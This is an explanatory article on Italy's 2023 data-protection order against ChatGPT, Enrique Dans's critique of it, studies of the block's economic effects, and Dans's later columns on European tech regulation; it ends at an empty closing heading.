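# Enrique Dans on Italy's 2023 ChatGPT Block and Europe's Data Protection Regulators

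## What Italy ordered in March 2023, and who Enrique Dans is

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante Privacy, or the Garante), ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy the next day and brought it back four weeks later. The Spanish academic and blogger Enrique Dans was among the critics of the block. On 12 April, while ChatGPT was still unavailable in Italy, he warned in *La compleja regulación de la tecnología* (Dans, 2023) that the restriction would make Italians less competitive at work.

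Dans is professor of innovation at IE University in Madrid and has taught at IE since 1990. His curriculum vitae, *Enrique Dans* (2025), lists a science degree, an MBA and a doctorate in management from the University of California, Los Angeles, for which he studied newspapers' move to the screen and the effects of information technology in small firms. He has written a daily technology blog since February 2003, and by his own count it gets more than ten thousand visits a day. In September 2026, *La inteligencia artificial no puede optimizar lo que no entiende* (Dans, 2026) continued the blog's series on AI in companies. He also writes a weekly column for the online newspaper El Español, on whose board he sat from 2015 to 2020. In December 2025, his column in Invertia, the paper's business section, *¿Y tú? ¿Cómo piensas?* (Dans, 2025), described today's chatbots as only a rough first version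 of what is coming. He discloses some ties to technology firms, including an advisory seat at the machine learning company BigML and the title of "Key Opinion Leader" at Huawei. His academic papers are mostly about e-commerce, online marketing and what firms gain from their spending on IT. He is a commentator trained in management, not a lawyer or an AI researcher, so his background is more relevant to how a restriction affects the adoption of a technology than to whether the Garante read the law correctly.

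### The law behind the order

The law in question is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data across the EU since 2018. Meyer (2023), in *Italy bans ChatGPT*, describes personal data as any data that someone can connect with an identifiable individual. For a chatbot, this includes its users' accounts, payment details and whatever they type. It also includes the name or life story of anyone who appears in the web pages on which the company trained its model, even if they have never opened ChatGPT.

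Processing is an equally broad term that covers collecting, storing and using data. All processing needs a legal basis from the six listed in Article 6 of the GDPR, three of which matter here. A company can get the person's consent. It can show that it needs the data to perform a contract with the person, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. Or it can rely on legitimate interest, which means it has a good reason of its own that the person's rights do not outweigh. A company relying on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask first, but people have a right to object afterwards.

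Each EU country has an independent data protection authority to enforce these rules. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was confused about this independence, and announced that the company was withdrawing ChatGPT in deference to the Italian government. *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023), a post on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's site, casilli.fr, points out that the government had nothing to do with the order.

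Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU answers for cross-border processing mainly to the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment. Ireland's authority therefore usually leads on American technology groups with European headquarters in Dublin. In the spring of 2023, the GDPR applied to OpenAI because it offered its service to people in the EU, but it had no establishment there and so no lead authority. Any national authority could therefore act against it alone, as Italy's Garante did.

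### The leak and the four grounds

A data leak on 20 March triggered the order. In its account of the outage, OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user information. The servers shared a pool of connections, each with one queue for requests and another for answers. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed on the connection and could be returned to the next person who made a request. That morning OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancellations.

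Some users then saw the titles of strangers' conversations. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses, card types, card expiry dates and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed extremely few people had data that actually reached someone else.

Oddly, the leak does not appear in the order. Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) refers only to numerous media reports about how ChatGPT operates. The leak does feature in the announcement of the following day, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) relayed it. In its final decision on the case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority confirmed that news of the bug had prompted it to open the inquiry. So the leak drew the Garante's attention, but the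 grounds for the order concerned how ChatGPT worked on an ordinary day. There were four:

- OpenAI gave no information about its processing, either to users or to the other people whose data it had collected. The relevant provision is Article 13, on what a company must tell people when it collects data from them. (Article 14, the parallel rule for data that a company gets from elsewhere, is not in the order, though the complaint about non-users would seem to belong there.)
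- OpenAI had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and using it to train its algorithms. This is Article 6.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, which made the processing inaccurate. Accuracy is one of the general principles in Article 5. Meyer called the provision relatively obscure and noted that it would be a novel legal hurdle for generative AI, since such models regularly make things up.
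- OpenAI's terms reserved ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, but nothing checked anyone's age, so younger children could get answers unsuited to their development. Article 8 covers children's consent to online services.

The Garante also cited Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into a product from the start. It listed the five articles together without saying which ground each one supported, so the pairing above is based on what each article covers.

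The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for the full panel. The panel ratified the order on 8 April. Meyer observed that European privacy regulators rarely impose a temporary ban when they open an investigation, and linked the haste to the mood of that week. On 29 March Elon Musk and many technologists had called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, and the next day the European Consumer Organisation had asked regulators to investigate ChatGPT.

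### What the order required and what OpenAI did

The limitation took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and offer any justification. Several accounts blur this distinction, including Meyer's, which said OpenAI had 20 days to comply with the ban. The maximum fine was €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Documents seen by Meyer's magazine, Fortune, projected OpenAI's 2022 revenue at under $30 million. At that level, 4% would have been less than $1.2 million, so the maximum fine would have been €20 million. Ignoring the order could also have brought criminal penalties under Italian law.

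The order limited the processing of data and did not mention switching off ChatGPT. The jurist Vitalba Azzollini objected at once to the word "block", insisting in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* (2023) that the Garante had not blocked the service. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT on the evening of 31 March. In a notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Italy's Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*, the company told Italian visitors that it had done so "at the request of the Italian Garante" and offered refunds to anyone who had bought a subscription in March. It also maintained that it complied with the GDPR.

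The post on casilli.fr treats OpenAI's withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy as a corporate decision and argues that the company still had 20 days to fix things. It also suggests that the aim was to win public sympathy and put pressure on the regulator, but this is a guess. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, describe the withdrawal as a result of the order. Their reading fits the order's text better, because the 20 days were not a grace period and OpenAI had to stop processing data immediately. ChatGPT cannot answer users without processing their accounts and prompts, so the company had no obvious way to keep serving them.

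Still, the withdrawal covered less than the order did. The order applied to everyone in Italy whose data OpenAI processed through ChatGPT, and switching off the website did nothing for Italians whose data had already been used to train the model. Meyer found it unclear whether the Garante also wanted ChatGPT to stop giving out information about them. The withdrawal also didn't cut Italy off from OpenAI's models altogether. In *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the company's interface for software developers still worked, as did Microsoft's Bing, which had a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. This is only one forum post, but it suggests that Italians lost just ChatGPT itself, the version most people used.

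### The conditions, and the return on 28 April

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the Garante's panel by video on 5 April. On 6 and 7 April the company wrote to promise cooperation and ask the Garante to withdraw its order. On 11 April the panel set its terms in a second order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The panel would suspend the limitation once OpenAI had met the first seven of nine conditions, and it gave the company until 30 April to meet those seven. The Garante announced these terms on 12 April, the day Dans's column came out.

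| | What the Garante required | What OpenAI reported on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public notice telling users and non-users how it trains on their data and what rights they have | A privacy policy covering training, on its site and in its help centre |
| 2 | A tool for people in Italy, users or not, to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | An online form for objection and deletion, plus an email address for requests |
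| 3 | A tool to correct false personal data, or to erase it where correction is technically impossible | Research on correction still under way; requests by the same form or by email |
| 4 | A link to the notice before sign-up, and the notice shown to existing users at their first visit | Links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages; a pop-up window for existing users |
| 5 | No more reliance on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; consent or legitimate interest instead | Legitimate interest |
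| 6 | If legitimate interest, an easy way for users to object | An opt-out form |
| 7 | An age gate to exclude minors by their declared age | A date-of-birth check that stops under-13s; those aged 13 to 17 must confirm parental consent |
| 8 | A plan for real age verification by 31 May, in operation by 30 September | Not yet due |
| 9 | An information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Not yet due |

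Condition 5 has the most legal substance. With contract as the legal basis, OpenAI could treat training on people's conversations as part of delivering the service they had signed up for. The Garante ruled that out and let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the press release on the terms, explicitly reserves the regulator's right to check that choice later. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which did not require it to ask people for permission first.

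OpenAI did less than two of the conditions seem to demand. It had no working method for correcting false statements about people, although condition 3 accepted erasure instead. Condition 7 called for an age gate that shut out minors, but OpenAI's gate let teenagers through if they declared that a parent had agreed. It relied on what users typed in for both age and parental consent. None of the seven conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model or stop collecting text from the web. They required notices, forms, an age question and a change of legal basis, which helps to explain how the company could meet them in under three weeks.

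ChatGPT returned to Italy on Friday 28 April, two days before the deadline, Fortune (2023) reported. It had been unavailable there for 28 days. The Garante welcomed the changes, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the new information also reached people outside Europe. The Garante had asked for tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI opened its training opt-out to all European users, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* noted. This included users in countries that had not ordered any changes.

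The Garante suspended its limitation but kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. It announced a €15 million fine in December 2024 (Garante Privacy, 2024), and a court annulled the fine in 2026.

### Spain opens an inquiry

Spain's authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), moved more slowly. In *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT*, Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro (2023) date the start of its response to the beginning of April. With the Italian order as background, the AEPD asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities coordinate, to make ChatGPT a priority for joint action. On 13 April the AEPD announced a preliminary inquiry into OpenAI, on the ground that the service could affect people's rights. In such an inquiry, which comes before any formal proceedings, the authority gathers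 facts to decide whether there is a case to bring.

The AEPD could act under existing data protection law while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. In its annual report, *Memoria 2023*, the agency took the position that data protection law applies to AI systems that process personal data, and that data protection authorities keep their full powers over those systems.

The AEPD did not limit OpenAI's processing, and ChatGPT remained available in Spain throughout the four weeks it was unavailable in Italy.

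In April, the EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT so that national authorities could share information and coordinate any enforcement. OpenAI had no lead authority, so nothing else obliged them to act together, and Italy and Spain had already responded differently to the same service under the same law. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that when the Garante let ChatGPT return, it said its review would also continue within the taskforce. At the end of April 2023, ChatGPT was available in Italy and Spain, and both countries' authorities still had open inquiries into it.

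## Dans's argument against the Italian block, and the evidence on its cost

Dans's column of 12 April is mostly about how governments should regulate language models in general. He mentions the Italian block twice, first as news and then as the example supporting his conclusion. The column seems to be the only text he published about the block that spring.

### The steps of the argument

Dans opens with the Biden administration, which was consulting the public about certifying models before companies could market them, and with the Chinese authorities, who planned to demand security audits. He then asks why technology is so hard to regulate. His argument goes roughly like this:

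1. Moratoria on AI are impossible. Dans is absolutely certain that they would not hold, and that they would simply hand an advantage to whoever ignored them.
2. The people who write the rules are usually politicians who "tocan de oído" (play by ear), not experts.
3. Societies notice the dangers of a technology before they notice the danger of adopting it slowly, because living things fear change.
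4. Regulation therefore tends to be timid and to restrict too much.
5. Too much restriction prevents adoption, which costs competitiveness. Algorithms may or may not replace people, but people who can use them will certainly replace people who can't.
6. So a generation of Italians will grow up without easy access to these tools and will be less competitive at work than other nationalities. Companies that can't use them because of regulation will lose out too, and in what he calls our Darwinian capitalist system that means they disappear.

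Dans accepts the need for rules. He calls it absurd to expect technology to regulate itself, and thinks there is already good proof of that. But he doesn't say what rules he wants or who should write them, and he mentions the American and Chinese plans without endorsing either.

He also denies that language models are intelligent or a new technology. He argues that machine learning has been automating tasks for decades, and that a chatbot applies it to language by brute force, completing sentences with the most probable words given its training documents. He thinks seeing intelligence or consciousness in this is slightly demeaning to humans.

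Dans's claim that tools like ChatGPT aren't intelligent is compatible with his prediction of ruin for companies that can't use them. A spreadsheet isn't intelligent either, but a company that couldn't use one would be in trouble.

### How well the steps fit Italy

The point about moratoria has little bearing on the Italian case, because a voluntary pause works only if all rival developers hold back, while the Garante's order bound one company.

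"Politicians who play by ear" is a poor description of the Garante, an independent authority applying a law that was almost five years old. The best-known politician to comment took Dans's side. Matteo Salvini, one of Italy's two deputy prime ministers, criticised the block as excessive, according to *Italy Boots ChatGPT*, a news item from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI.

A better version of this complaint is that a regulator can know the law well and still misunderstand the technology. In *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, a case study from the London School of Economics, Gualdi and Cordella (2024) argue that the Italian regulators failed to recognise what is distinctive about generative AI. They think rigid legal frameworks are poorly suited to such a fluid technology, and that interventions will probably fall short of their aims until someone resolves this mismatch.

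Gualdi and Cordella's argument helps Dans's case, but it depends on a premise he rejects, that generative AI has technological properties of its own. He thinks language models are old methods at a larger scale. The Garante also showed some technical awareness when it accepted erasing false data as a substitute for correcting it.

The Italian case gives more support to the claim that people see the dangers of a technology sooner than the danger of adopting it slowly. The Garante's job is to protect personal data, and none of the four grounds in its order concerns what Italians would lose without ChatGPT. Even an expert regulator will tend to look at one kind of harm if it has only one task.

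The claim is doubtful as a general rule about technology, though, and Dans himself has given a counterexample. In a February 2026 interview with Business Insider's Spanish edition, he said social networks should be banned for the whole population. If he is right, governments have restricted social networks far too little.

The column also leaves out most of the Garante's case. Dans describes the concern as one about the information OpenAI stores on its users. He doesn't mention the training data, the false statements about individuals or the missing age check. This makes the trade look more lopsided than it was, with a worry about user records on one side and a generation's careers on the other. (Nor was Italy the first country to ban ChatGPT, as he wrote. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, list China, Russia and North Korea before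 it.)

The word "generation" is the weakest part of the column. The newspaper published the column at 02:59 on 12 April, when ChatGPT had been unavailable in Italy for less than two weeks. Dans could not have known the Garante's terms for lifting the block, which became news only that afternoon, in ANSA's *OpenAI must take action on ChatGPT by 30/4* (2023). But the original order already described the limitation as temporary. The block lasted four weeks, which was too short to shape anyone's working life.

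Dans also seems too certain that people who use algorithms will replace people who don't. He sounded less sure of a similar claim a month later. In his 17 May column, *El futuro ecosistema de la IA*, Dans (2023) wrote that an office worker with well-tuned generative algorithms might be able to do work that used to take several people, but added that this was at least what the big technology companies wanted to believe, and that it remained to be seen.

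### What happened to Italian programmers

Economists could study the block's effect on people's output because it was sudden and affected only one country. Several teams used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much output changed in Italy when ChatGPT was blocked, then subtracted the change over the same days in similar countries that still had it. The result is the effect of the block, provided that output in Italy and the other countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

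Programmers are easy to study this way because many work in public on GitHub, which stores code and timestamps every action. Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University, finished their first paper on 20 April 2023, before ChatGPT had returned. They compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and report in their abstract that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block.

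That number refers only to the chance that a developer would publish a release, a packaged version of a program that others can download. About 2.4% of the developers in the relevant group published one on a given day, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points, or roughly half. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and the effect on releases was no longer significant over the next three business days.

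Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at how people got around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and Tor hides a user's location by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor both rose in Italy after the block, relative to other EU countries. The economists suggested that developers produced less because they were busy trying to regain access to ChatGPT. This is plausible, but their data can't show how anyone spent those two days.

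A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They used a much larger sample and reached a different conclusion, and the abstract no longer includes the 50% figure. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues then studied the block over a longer period in *Beyond Code* (2025) and disagreed with them.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
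|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the block and four after it began | Eight weeks before, the four weeks of the block, and four weeks after |
| Overall output | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced developers | More output, of higher quality | The largest productivity losses |
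| More experienced developers | Little change, except fewer resolved issues | Larger effects on learning and on sharing knowledge |

Surprisingly, novices did better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days of the block, they were about 10% more likely to produce something on GitHub, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving novices code with errors they couldn't recognise. They cite an analysis of its answers to 517 programming questions, in which 52% of the answers were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may have been a distraction, but they had no data on its use to determine which explanation was right.

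The only clear harm was to routine work. Across all Italian users, the chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4%.

Bonabi and colleagues object that four days is too short, because software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so the effects of losing a tool may take weeks to appear. This objection seems right to me only about the length of the window.

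The four days fell in the week before Easter, and the novices' gain was already shrinking by the end. A longer window leaves more time for unrelated events to affect Italy differently from its neighbours, but the longer study is still the better guide to the block's total effect because it covers the whole period. If developers never made up the lost work, a 6.4% loss over four weeks comes to about half a percent of a year's output.

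The finding closest to Dans's worry is that developers' skill acquisition fell by 8.4% when ChatGPT was blocked. Bonabi and colleagues measured this by developers' use of programming languages that were new to them. A loss like that could add up if a restriction lasted for years. But learning a programming language is different from learning to work with AI, and developers facing a long restriction would have had time to switch to other tools, such as GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant from GitHub and OpenAI that worked in Italy throughout the block.

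Both teams could see only public projects. Much commercial programming happens in private ones, so neither result says much about Italian software companies.

### Analysts and share prices

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied Italian companies' share prices and how well investors were informed about them in the working paper *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the block.

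This is a very large effect for the temporary loss of one four-month-old chatbot. Investors may have feared a much longer restriction or more restrictions to come, or something else may have hurt the more exposed companies that month. Either way, share prices reflect what investors expect, so the figure can't show that these companies actually became less competitive.

The evidence on financial analysts is more direct. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues ran analysts' writing through tools that detect AI-generated text (*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Journal of Accounting & Economics, 2025). During the block, analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. News about the company can't easily explain the gap, since both groups were following it.

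Italians fell behind foreigners in the same job, which is closer to what Dans predicted than any other finding on the block. But the gap was in the number of forecasts they made over a few weeks, and the Italians' forecasts were not necessarily worse.

The working paper also reports wider bid-ask spreads, the gap between what buyers offer for a share and what sellers will accept. Spreads tend to widen when some traders know more than others. They widened most for companies with few institutional investors, few foreign investors and little analyst coverage. Foreign investors could still use ChatGPT during the block. In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu explained that ChatGPT particularly helps small investors gather information.

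### What Italians thought of the block

*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) covers 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT on X, formerly Twitter, from the week before the block to the week after it. A language model classified the tone of each post. The share of negative posts rose from 34% before the block to 61% during it, then fell to 36% afterwards.

A post could count as negative, however, because the writer was furious with OpenAI for taking their data rather than with the Garante. So the researchers read a random sample of 750 posts. Of these, 152 made an argument about the Garante's intervention, with 100 against it and 52 in favour.

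Dans's argument was common among the critics. Twenty-two posts complained that Italy was holding back innovation or falling behind other countries, and another 12 worried about businesses. But 25 called the block authoritarian, and 22 thought it pointless because other companies already had everyone's data. The most frequent argument in the sample, made in 28 posts, supported the block on privacy and security grounds.

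Bolici and colleagues conclude that bans like this are unpopular and probably ineffective. The claim about unpopularity is reasonable for people who post on X, but they are not a cross-section of Italians. Whether the block was effective depends on its purpose. Searches for VPNs rose sharply, and some users posted instructions for getting around the block, so it certainly did not keep all Italians away from ChatGPT. This evidence is less relevant to whether the Garante got OpenAI to change its practices, which the researchers did not measure.

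Determined Italians could still get around the block with tools such as VPNs, which also weakens Dans's argument a little. But he wrote "easy access", and access was no longer easy. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers prohibit VPNs on their devices, so this workaround was probably least available at work, where Dans thought access mattered most.

### A warning about longer restrictions

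Dans's argument is much stronger without the remark about a "generation" of Italians, when the column is read as a warning about where such measures could lead. In his last paragraph, he writes that if regulation stops a country's companies from using language models, they will be less competitive. He ends by saying that the medium-term consequences remain to be seen.

In early April 2023 there was some reason to worry about this. The order had no end date. Earlier that year the Garante had told the developer of another chatbot, Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, and *Italy Boots ChatGPT* mentioned reports that French, German and Irish regulators were considering similar action. Others made the same argument. A week before Dans's column, The Next Web published *Italy’s ChatGPT ban sets a worrying precedent for EU startups* (2023), and the industry experts quoted in ITPro's *Italy’s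 ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts* called the block a hindrance to innovation.

The studies can't confirm or refute this warning. Each depends on a difference in access between Italy and its neighbours, which ended on 28 April. If Italian companies used less AI than French ones in 2026, their size, industries or workers' training could explain it, but a four-week block in 2023 probably wouldn't. The studies of programmers and analysts also followed people who already had careers, while Dans was worried about people who had yet to start one. Testing his warning would require a country that went without these tools for years while otherwise similar countries used them, along with data on its workers' wages and its companies' sales abroad.

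## What Dans has said about European regulation since 2023

After the spring of 2023, Dans's columns for El Español turned from Italy to the EU as a whole. He had already blamed Europe's lack of technology giants largely on "excessive regulation at the beginning" in IE Insights' *In Conversation with Enrique Dans and Diego Hidalgo*, an undated discussion that seems to predate ChatGPT. In his columns over the next three years, he applied this view to jobs, phones, cars and AI models. He also wrote several columns defending European rules.

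### Jobs, app stores and missing features

In October 2023, Dans discussed a survey by a research centre at his own university, in which 68% of Europeans wanted governments to limit AI to protect jobs. In *La IA y el cortoplacismo*, Dans (2023) thought such limits would destroy the jobs they were meant to save. If EU law stopped companies from replacing workers with algorithms, he expected that they would keep paying people for work that software did faster and with fewer mistakes. American and Chinese competitors would use the software instead, and the European companies would close.

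Dans makes the same argument here as in April 2023, about a different law, but he now puts more of the blame on voters. He writes that politicians think four years ahead and will supply whatever rule a worried public asks for. But the law he attacks, a ban on replacing people, is hypothetical. He names no government that had proposed one, and respondents asked for limits, which could mean much less than a ban.

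Dans was more generous to Brussels in March 2024. In *Regula, que algo queda…*, Dans (2024) argues that a legal system that tries to anticipate every harm is unfriendly to innovators, and that a market split by language and national law makes things worse. In his view, the EU therefore uses access to its 448 million fairly wealthy consumers to make foreign companies accept its rules. The newest example was the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that puts extra duties on a few dominant platforms. Dans doesn't reproach the EU for this, because he thinks it is trying to protect people's rights, but he doubts that anyone can lead in technology by regulating it.

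In the same column, Dans gives his clearest description of the American approach's drawbacks. He writes that if Facebook had started in Europe, it might never have become a tool for manipulating elections or inciting genocide, but it would also have grown less.

By June, Dans (2024) had taken a sharper tone in *Estados Unidos inventa, China copia… y Europa regula*. He wrote that companies had until then launched in Europe despite its strict rules and treated the occasional fine as a cost of doing business. As products changed faster, he expected companies to launch everywhere else first and leave Europeans with older versions. His examples were Apple, which was withholding the AI features of its next iPhone software from the EU, and Tesla, whose most advanced driving features European drivers couldn't use even if they had paid for them. He asked whether Europeans would accept a regulator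 that treated them like idiots.

Dans (2024) criticised European regulation most strongly in *Querida UE, no me protejas tanto* ("Dear EU, don't protect me so much"), published on Christmas Eve. He begins by calling himself a convinced pro-European and crediting the EU with modernising Spain, then accuses it of trying to regulate absolutely everything. He says many AI models are unavailable in Europe because their makers fear enormous fines. He also returns to Tesla, this time complaining as a driver that his car keeps checking that he is awake.

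Dans thinks the harm is easy to prove by comparing Europe's innovation in recent decades with that of the United States or China. But the three differ in more than regulation, and the comparison can't isolate its effect. In his own March column, Dans also blamed Europe's fragmented market and described a Chinese state that decides which companies may operate and which products they may launch. If China innovates under that much control, strict rules alone can't explain why Europe innovates less.

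### Criticism and support in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Dans criticised a Spanish government proposal for fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for failing to label AI-generated content properly. In *Multas millonarias por deepfakes*, Dans (2025) accepts that labels could be useful but expects them to fail where they matter most. He argues that a fine from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, would hardly affect someone spreading a fake election video from a server abroad, and that people can remove or alter digital marks. He thinks large platforms could comply, while small companies would face the cost of labelling and uncertainty about what counts as AI-generated. He also finds it contradictory to threaten companies with such fines while offering them about €150 million in subsidies to develop or adopt AI.

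Dans didn't want AESIA to become a labelling police force, and preferred digital education, transparent platforms and international cooperation. These are reasonable aims, but a voter can't tell from them whether a particular video is real. His point about small companies is more persuasive because it concerns who would bear the cost and doesn't depend on labels being useless.

From October 2025 his tone softened. In *Europa quiere aplicar la inteligencia artificial, no solo regularla*, Dans (2025) welcomed Apply AI, a billion-euro EU plan to get AI into sectors such as health, energy and farming. He wrote that regulation should be a platform and not a wall. Exactly a year after asking the EU to protect him less, he defended its privacy law in *Privacidad en retirada* (Dans, 2025). He conceded that the GDPR is imperfect and unevenly enforced, but called Europe's insistence on privacy as a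 right indispensable.

By the spring of 2026, Dans was complaining mostly that Europe does too little besides regulate. In *Los no alineados digitales*, Dans (2026) calls the AI Act, the DMA and several other EU digital laws extremely important, but compares regulating without an industry to demanding healthy diets without supermarkets. A month later, in *Europa quiere soberanía tecnológica… pero sigue alquilando su futuro*, Dans (2026) notes that large European companies rent American cloud services because these are often better, cheaper and easier to expand. European alternatives tend to fail because of cost, lack of scale or bureaucracy. This account of Europe's weakness is more convincing than the one he gave in December 2024, and it makes regulation a much smaller part of the problem.

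Dans has also become more sympathetic to workers who worry about AI. In 2023 he called them short-sighted for wanting protection from it. Dans (2026), in *¿Cae mal la inteligencia artificial?*, calls their worry a logical response to a technology entering their lives without a matching social contract. He wants society to regulate AI, audit it and give it explicit social aims, and he criticises the industry for lobbying to soften the rules. He still considers outright opposition to AI short-sighted.

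Dans raises competitiveness in nearly all of these columns, along with the idea that people instinctively fear new technology. In *Inteligencia artificial y educación*, Dans (2025) applied that idea, almost unchanged from his column on Italy, to schools that had banned ChatGPT.

### Few of his examples concern data protection

Most of the later complaints are about something other than the GDPR:

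| Example | Date | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on replacing workers with algorithms | October 2023 | None; the law is hypothetical |
| Apple's delayed AI features | June 2024 | The DMA, according to Apple |
| Tesla's driving features | June and December 2024 | Vehicle safety approval |
| AI models unavailable in Europe | December 2024 | Dans names neither models nor laws |
| Fines for unlabelled AI content | September 2025 | A Spanish bill to apply the EU's AI Act |
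| Advertising based on tracking users | February 2026 | Mainly the GDPR, which he wants Spain to enforce harder |

In a statement on 21 June 2024, five days before Dans's column, Apple blamed the DMA, saying that the duty to make its products work with competitors' could force it to compromise users' privacy and security. Apple was in dispute with the European Commission over the law at the time, so it had an interest in blaming it. But the rollout fits Apple's account. Macs, which the DMA's duties didn't cover, got the features in the EU that autumn, while European iPhones didn't get them until the spring of 2025. A problem with data protection law would probably have delayed both.

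Dans was right that a European rule caused the delay, at least by Apple's account. But he was wrong to present it as a regulator protecting people from a risky product, because the DMA exists to stop dominant companies from shutting out competitors. He was right about the timing, since Europeans did get the features later than Americans, though they waited months rather than years.

Tesla's obstacle was the approval a car needs before it can go on European roads, which largely follows United Nations rules on steering and driver assistance. Dans writes that statistics prove the features far safer than human driving, but gives no figures. In the United States too, Tesla told drivers in 2024 to supervise the system at all times. Any safety record from those years therefore covers the software together with an attentive human, so it can't show that checks on the driver's attention are unnecessary.

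The unavailable AI models are the example closest to the Italian case, and this example has better evidence behind it than Dans offered. *AI at Risk in the EU*, a journal article, compares how Britain and the EU treated Meta's plan to train its generative model on its users' public data. Under broadly the same data protection law, Britain quickly accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis, while the EDPB took months to issue an opinion that each national authority then had to interpret for itself. This supports Dans's complaint that companies can't be sure where they stand in Europe, but it also suggests that the problem was how the authorities applied the law rather than the law's text.

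### Stronger enforcement for social networks

In *Enrique Dans*, a February 2026 interview with Business Insider, Dans called for a ban on social networks for everyone, while the Spanish government was planning one only for children under 16. He argued that most networks clearly break privacy law because they are funded by advertising that depends on constantly spying on people. He denied that a ban would be paternalistic and expected it to make room for new, more European networks.

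In the same interview he warned that American AI was on the wrong path, but this was about engineering. He thought American companies were spending vast sums on ever larger data centres, while Chinese developers with weaker chips had shown that better algorithms were the way forward. He didn't say that American models were dangerous or ask for rules on them. (He also has a business interest in AI now. He is involved in TuringDream, a start-up that uses it in education.)

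Six days after the interview, Dans published a more careful version of his case against social networks. In *¿Podría España prohibir redes sociales que basan su modelo de negocio*, Dans (2026) admits that Spain can't ban Instagram or TikTok by decree, though he adds that it would be fantastic to do so. He wants Spain to enforce the GDPR rigorously and to press in Brussels for a debate on whether advertising based on tracking people should stay legal. He knows this would reach well beyond social networks, to Google, advertising intermediaries and much of the press.

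He opposes the ban for under-16s altogether. He argues that a website can't exclude children without reliably checking everyone's age. Unless the check uses advanced cryptography to prove a person's age without revealing who they are, it needs identity documents or a central register, and a government could later use that register to control adults. This argument also applies to Italy, where the Garante had told OpenAI to plan real age verification for ChatGPT. Dans doesn't make the connection, but by his reasoning that condition could have put users' privacy at more risk than the date-of-birth question OpenAI introduced first.

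The February column also comes closest to giving his opinion on the AEPD. Without naming the agency, he says Spain should give its data protection authority real resources, punish abuses systematically and stop companies from treating fines as a mere cost of doing business. In June 2024 he had described fines as the price of doing business in Europe and complained that regulators aimed them at the products Europeans liked most.

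Searches found nothing by Dans on the AEPD's ChatGPT inquiry, its 2024 order against Worldcoin, Italy's fine on OpenAI and its annulment, or the Garante's block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, though he may have written about any of these on his daily blog.

His view of the Worldcoin order would be especially useful, because the case resembles the Italian one. Worldcoin scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. According to the AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure which prevents Worldcoin*, people had complained that the company gave them too little information, collected data from minors and kept them from withdrawing their consent. The AEPD ordered the company to stop collecting and processing the data in Spain, using an urgent temporary measure much as the Garante had with OpenAI.

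### Whether one principle covers both

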